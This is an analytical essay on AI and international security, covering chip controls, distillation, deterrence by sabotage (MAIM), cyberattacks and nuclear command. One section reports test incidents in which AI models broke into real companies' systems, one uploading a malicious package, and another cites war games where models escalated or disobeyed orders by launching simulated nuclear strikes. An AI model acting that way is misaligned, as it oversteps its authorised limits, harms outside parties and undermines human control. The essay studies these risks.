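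On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique, according to Reuters. AI companies everywhere do indeed use distillation, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation accounts for their progress.

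An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one cause among several. In late 2026, American companies made their models harder to distil, partly by hiding more of the models' reasoning, and Chinese models may have fallen further behind. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the United States restricted chip rentals at about the same time and it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

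### Restricting access or preparing for its loss

Advanced chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of fissile material, since they are physical objects that governments can count and few companies can make. Hatz describes several proposals based on this comparison. "Chips for Peace" proposes that participating states regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely and limit what they supply to countries that do not join. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes tracking chips and securing model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

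In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner objects that nonproliferation plans for AI confuse limiting who can build the most advanced models of the day with keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands. Chip controls can help with the first goal, because a frontier model needs an enormous number of chips, but they are nearly useless for the second, because the number of chips needed for any given ability keeps falling. Toner says that work that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

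She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner would treat the delay before an AI ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare for it. Hospitals and power companies could improve their computer security, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers. She supports modest restrictions that lengthen the delay, such as keeping new models private for a time. Scharre has a similar aim but wants much tougher chip controls and sanctions on companies that distil American models. He thinks the United States might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months and should use the time to adapt.

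Suppose that hospitals need 15 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack. If restrictions delay the attack by only six months, hospitals are exposed for nine months, but an 18-month delay leaves them three months to spare. Restriction and preparation therefore work better together than the debate between their supporters sometimes suggests.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restriction. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, that the methods are widely known and that rival states can match the best models within months. They accept export controls on chips as a modest measure. But they say that to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, and do so again for each new technology. They also think a defence with a single chokepoint is brittle,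 because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

Toner and the two computer scientists, who mostly have terrorists in mind, go a little too far in denying that there is a bottleneck. Z.ai's reported delays suggest that a shortage of chips can slow a leading company, and an army that wants to run thousands of copies of a model needs far more chips than a hacker who wants one. Restricting chips is therefore a reasonable way for a government to try to limit a rival's military power, but a poor way to try to stop terrorists.

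The weak point in their proposal is that preparation may be too slow. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, and few hospitals or power companies can replace their systems that quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American government is bad at the patient, ordinary work that preparation requires. Toner accepts that if AI advances very fast, there may not be enough time to prepare, whatever anyone does.

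Hatz finds that critics object to the nuclear comparison for many of the reasons in the table above, and because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. She thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because nuclear history shows what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, seeing it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from joining them. China has little reason to accept chip limits that keep it permanently behind, and it may not see a shared interest in restraint until both it and the United States fear what the other's AI can do.

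## Whether the spread of military AI deters war or makes it more likely

Military AI can be a weapon, such as software that shuts down a power grid or steers a drone, which changes what a state can threaten. It can also aid command, as the Maven system does by helping American officers choose targets, which changes how fast officers act. A third use is finding an enemy's forces, for example by searching satellite pictures for missile launchers. This use is the most likely to disturb nuclear deterrence, because a state that can find its rival's missiles may hope to destroy them.

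### Can AI weapons deter?

Nuclear deterrence works even when retaliation is unlikely, because the damage would be so great. Today's AI weapons do far less damage. Drones can wreck an airfield and a cyberattack can close hospitals, but a government can expect to survive both. Retaliation with AI weapons therefore deters only if it is likely, as with conventional weapons.

AI might help someone make a weapon that causes vast damage, such as an engineered virus. James Fearon thinks this is the main danger, as he writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Fearon expects it to put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of individuals and small groups. Threats of retaliation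 work badly against them because they have no cities to lose.

A deterrent also has to survive an attack. An enemy could hardly destroy every copy of an AI model, but it could bomb the data centres that run the largest models. Unlike missiles, most cyberweapons exploit a flaw in the victim's software, which the victim may fix before the weapon is needed.

It is also harder to identify who launched an AI-assisted attack than a nuclear one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. Waltz could dismiss this problem for nuclear weapons, but with AI weapons the expected loss from retaliation exceeds the gain from attacking by a much smaller margin. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss twice the attacker's gain, and the attacker expects an 80 per cent chance of retaliation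 if it is identified. If identification is certain, its expected loss is 1.6 times the gain, so it holds back. If the victim has only an even chance of identifying it, the expected loss falls to 0.8 times the gain and the attack looks worthwhile.

Deterrence also requires rivals to judge each other's strength. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, and they know what a warhead does to a city. Cyberweapons are harder to judge, because a government that demonstrates its best one helps its enemies block it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, but nobody has an instrument that measures what an AI model might do.

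Such uncertainty is itself a cause of war. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, and that a war would cost each of them 10. If both think they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 55 by fighting, and no division of the 100 can give both that much. If both estimates were 55 per cent, each would expect 45, and they could settle.

Waltz's argument for small nuclear arsenals does not apply to AI weapons. Two states armed with drones and cyberweapons can each still hope to win a war with bearable losses, as Germany and France did in 1914.

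### Cheap defence and better information

The optimists' better argument is that AI can strengthen defence. An invader has to move soldiers and vehicles across open ground, where cheap drones can find and hit them. Suppose that conquering a neighbour is worth 100 to the invader, that the attempt brings losses of 40, and that it has an 80 per cent chance of success. The invader expects a net gain of 40. If the neighbour's drones cut the chance of success to 40 per cent and raise the losses to 60, the invader expects a net loss of 20. Unlike nuclear weapons, the drones can deter an invasion without threatening cities, and an accident with one will not kill a million people.

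By Waltz's test, a weapon that makes conquest harder should make war rarer. Ukraine's drones have inflicted heavy losses on advancing Russian forces. But Ukraine built most of them after the 2022 invasion, so they are better evidence that drones help a country hold out than that drones would have deterred the attack. A defence can also fail to deter if the invader thinks it has found a way to overcome it, and AI changes fast enough to encourage that belief. Drones, especially long-range ones, also help attackers, as Iran's attacks on its neighbours showed in 2026.

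AI might also reduce miscalculation. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that AGI would improve prediction and help governments understand each other. She considers the years before it arrives more dangerous, when nobody knows how far ahead a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that racing makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, but a government that fears sabotage has good reason to be secretive.

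Nuclear inspection is a more practical example of better information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Other software searches satellite images and trade records for signs of secret programmes. But AI can also help a state design a weapon with fewer experts and hide the work. Allison and Herzog model this as a contest, scoring the inspectors' ability at 50 today and the hiders' at 20, though they make clear that these scores are assumptions. They expect the hiders to improve steadily, because companies keep making general-purpose AI better at science, while inspectors tend to improve in jumps after a scandal such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. If so, the inspectors could lose their lead between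 scandals.

More accurate information can also make war more likely. If a government correctly learns from AI that its rival's missiles are vulnerable, an attack becomes more tempting.

### A deterrent based on sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, offers the best-known plan for keeping the peace during an AI race. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The three call their deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

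1. A state that had superintelligence to itself could invent weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. They would also fear that it might lose control of the AI.
3. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. They could do this because the largest AI projects need huge data centres, which are easy to find and hard to protect.
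4. Each government foresees this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Sabotage would start small and become more severe if the rival carried on. A government might first spy on a project and secretly corrupt its training, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to discuss these steps in advance. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. They compare such measures to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, leaving each open to the other's retaliation.

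Sabotage of this kind is a preventive attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that it reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace in the Cold War relied on neither superpower being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being ready to do so. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts that the two systems work differently and compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less reassuring now than it was in September 2025, when they made it, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again five months later.

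The first practical difficulty is detection. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Spies can also see a threat that is not there, for example by mistaking a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance.

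False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time but would also wrongly report a bid in 10 per cent of the years without one. About five in six of their warnings would then be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their plan. They add that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, finds this circular. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but gets them only if the threat has already worked. *AI Governance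 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a related problem with security at AI projects, which would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. But companies automate their research gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a rival to advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that by the time fully automated research begins, it may be too late to stop.

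Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a process would take months or years, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point, but an enemy that blacks out American cities knows it has done something extreme, while a company that automates another tenth of its research may not notice anything unusual.

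The objection about escalation is the most serious. In 2018 the first Trump administration suggested in its nuclear policy review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before sabotaging an American project, so the risk of nuclear retaliation might deter the sabotage that is meant to deter the United States. Mazarr and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation argued in 2025 that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without using nuclear weapons, and they foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

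MIRI doubts that smaller attacks would work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. If sabotage only delays a project, a government may have to threaten wider punishment, which would increase the danger of war.

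A delay may matter more in AI, however, than it did at Osirak. A lead in AI lasts only months, so six months of disruption could let the victim's rival catch up and have less to fear. This makes modest sabotage seem more useful than MIRI allows. But the saboteur might have to repeat it for years, and each attack could escalate the conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a race without agreed steps would be even more dangerous. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, but finds that the risk of escalation rises under deterrence by sabotage as well as in an unrestrained race. It predicts that any such deterrent will be temporary, because progress in chips and algorithms will make advanced AI easier to build.

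In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a plan can be more likely to fail than succeed even if each step is more likely than not.

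The critics instead propose making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to hide, disperse and protect their own projects, and to promise not to strike each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends similar resilience. Hendrycks and his colleagues regard heavy protection as provocative, because it could shelter a bid for dominance.

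Who is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would give one state control. If it came in a single leap, rivals would fear protected data centres and might attack before the protection was finished. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, with many advantages taking years to turn into factories and weapons. In that case, protecting data centres would remove a reason to attack without making anyone much more afraid. His view seems more likely to hold for weapons that have to be built than for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Governments' beliefs will also matter as much as the facts. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, warns that a state might attack out of fear of a breakthrough that was never possible.

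### Models that mistook real companies for a simulation

Governments also have to control their own AI, whatever they intend. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

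Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) blamed both the configuration and the models' behavior. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

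In these incidents the models mistook real companies for part of an exercise. This was the opposite of the error in the Tampa false alarm of 1962, when officers mistook a training tape for a real attack. Sagan's argument applies well to both, since in each case an ordinary human mistake got past safeguards that should have caught it.

Less careful operators will probably do worse than Anthropic, which employs specialists to study such failures and published what it found. An army's hacking unit would have strong reasons to keep a similar failure secret, so other armies could not learn from it. If the unit used an open-weight model, nobody outside the unit could switch it off. In a crisis, the victim of a stray attack might mistake it for the start of a war.

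Mistakes become more frequent as a state runs more operations. Suppose that one hacking operation in 1,000 hits the wrong target. A human team that runs 50 operations a year would make such a mistake about once in 20 years. A state that uses AI to run 10,000 operations a year should expect about ten mistakes a year.

The comparison with armed forces has limits. The testers had asked the models to hack, and a well-run military network has more barriers between it and the internet. A stray cyberattack is also far less destructive than a stray warhead. The incidents are good evidence that capable models can do real harm while following what they take to be instructions, but they do not show that the models wanted to escape.

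AI that advises commanders could cause a different kind of error. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and found that some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These models are now old, and a written game is a poor imitation of a government in a crisis. Still, the American armed forces plan to connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to sort information for commanders, so how models handle a crisis matters even if they never control a weapon.

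### Cyberattacks below the level of war

AI is already making small attacks cheaper. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these may have involved AI, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*.

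The British centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This suggests that defenders can still stop attackers who use AI, and it supports the argument for preparing for dangerous AI rather than trying to restrict it.

Many organisations do not follow good security practice, and even those that do will suffer more successful attacks as attempts increase. If good practice stops 99 per cent of attacks, 100 out of 10,000 will succeed, and 300 out of 30,000. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

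Most of this evidence covers criminals as well as governments, so it does not measure conflict between states. But governments have the same tools, and a state that feels safe from nuclear war may feel freer to use them, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. Such attacks are most likely to lead to war if they happen during an existing crisis. If India's power grid failed while its army was mobilising against Pakistan, Indian leaders would have little time to find out whether Pakistan's army, a criminal gang or a third country was responsible.

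### Finding hidden missiles

AI is most likely to affect nuclear war by helping one state find another's missiles. Missile submarines depend on the ocean to hide them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written at OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, that research would have made a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States is building would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The scenario is not a forecast, but submarines take decades to build and replace, so navies cannot easily wait to see whether it comes true.

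An attacker would have to find all of the submarines. If a state keeps four at sea and an enemy has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each one, independently of the others, there is still about a 4 per cent chance that at least one survives, which by Waltz's reasoning is more than enough to deter an attack. But the chances may not be independent, because a new sensor that can find one submarine might find them all.

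Fearon doubts that even AGI would make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its command systems from the internet. He concludes that even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear rival. This seems right for Russia and the United States, and probably for China, but it is much less certain for North Korea or Pakistan, which have fewer weapons, few ways to hide them at sea and less AI of their own. AI therefore weakens Waltz's argument most for small arsenals, which the argument was meant to justify.

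A government that fears its missiles have become easier to find may disperse them and loosen its control over them, even if its deterrent is intact. Doing so makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

Attacks on command systems could have a similar effect. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. Many of these groups used it in a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

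### Warning systems that people trust too much

AI could also make nuclear forces safer. It can compare data from many sensors in seconds, so it might recognise a false alarm caused by a flock of geese or a training tape before anyone panicked. Earlier warning of real attacks would give leaders more time to think, and a state that trusts its warning system has less need to keep its missiles on alert.

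On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the computer was mistaken and did not pass the report on. The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly information that fitted their suspicions, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare later that year.

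An AI system has little real data on nuclear attacks to learn from, and people tend to trust machines that are usually right. Suppose that a warning system produces ten false alarms a decade and that officers reject 99 per cent of them. On average, 0.1 false alarms a decade reach the country's leader. If a new AI system cuts the false alarms to two, but officers trust it more and reject only 90 per cent, 0.2 reach the leader, twice as many as before. The improvement helps only if officers stay sceptical, which is harder when the system is usually right.

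### Threatening to leave the decision to a machine

The Soviet Union also built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own, because new missiles leave so little time to respond.

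Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a leader lets a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. People may doubt a leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, but a machine will carry it out unless someone programs it to hold back. Handing over the decision may therefore make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

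They tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Everyone read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in the future and warns NATO countries not to help the Estonians in certain ways. Some read a vague warning, others an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and others an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the warning, and whether Britain should give in.

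Explicit threats, whether automated or under human control, were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. All three studies found some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more believable or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. Automated threats also had drawbacks for Russia, since they made the public more afraid of it, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. Members of the public thought an accidental launch was more likely under automation than under human control, but the politicians did not.

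A survey cannot show what a cabinet would do during a real invasion, and the politicians knew their answers would have no consequences. The study is most useful as a warning that an automated system could tempt a government that wants to win a dispute as well as one that fears a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system. A government could also get some of the benefit by pretending to have one, which would make it harder for its rivals to know how dangerous a crisis was.

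### American and Chinese statements on human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that the United States and China should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

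US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

These promises are worth having, because neither government gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war and each would like to know that the other agrees. But nobody can check them, and they do not bind Russia, Pakistan or North Korea. They also require so little that Dead Hand would have met them, since an officer in the bunker still had to order the launch, even though he would have had almost nothing to go on except the machine's report.

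A less publicised agreement may prove more useful. After an earlier summit in September 2026, Washington announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. If an American or Chinese model broke into the other country's systems by mistake, as Claude did with private companies, the channel would let one government quickly tell the other that it was a mistake.
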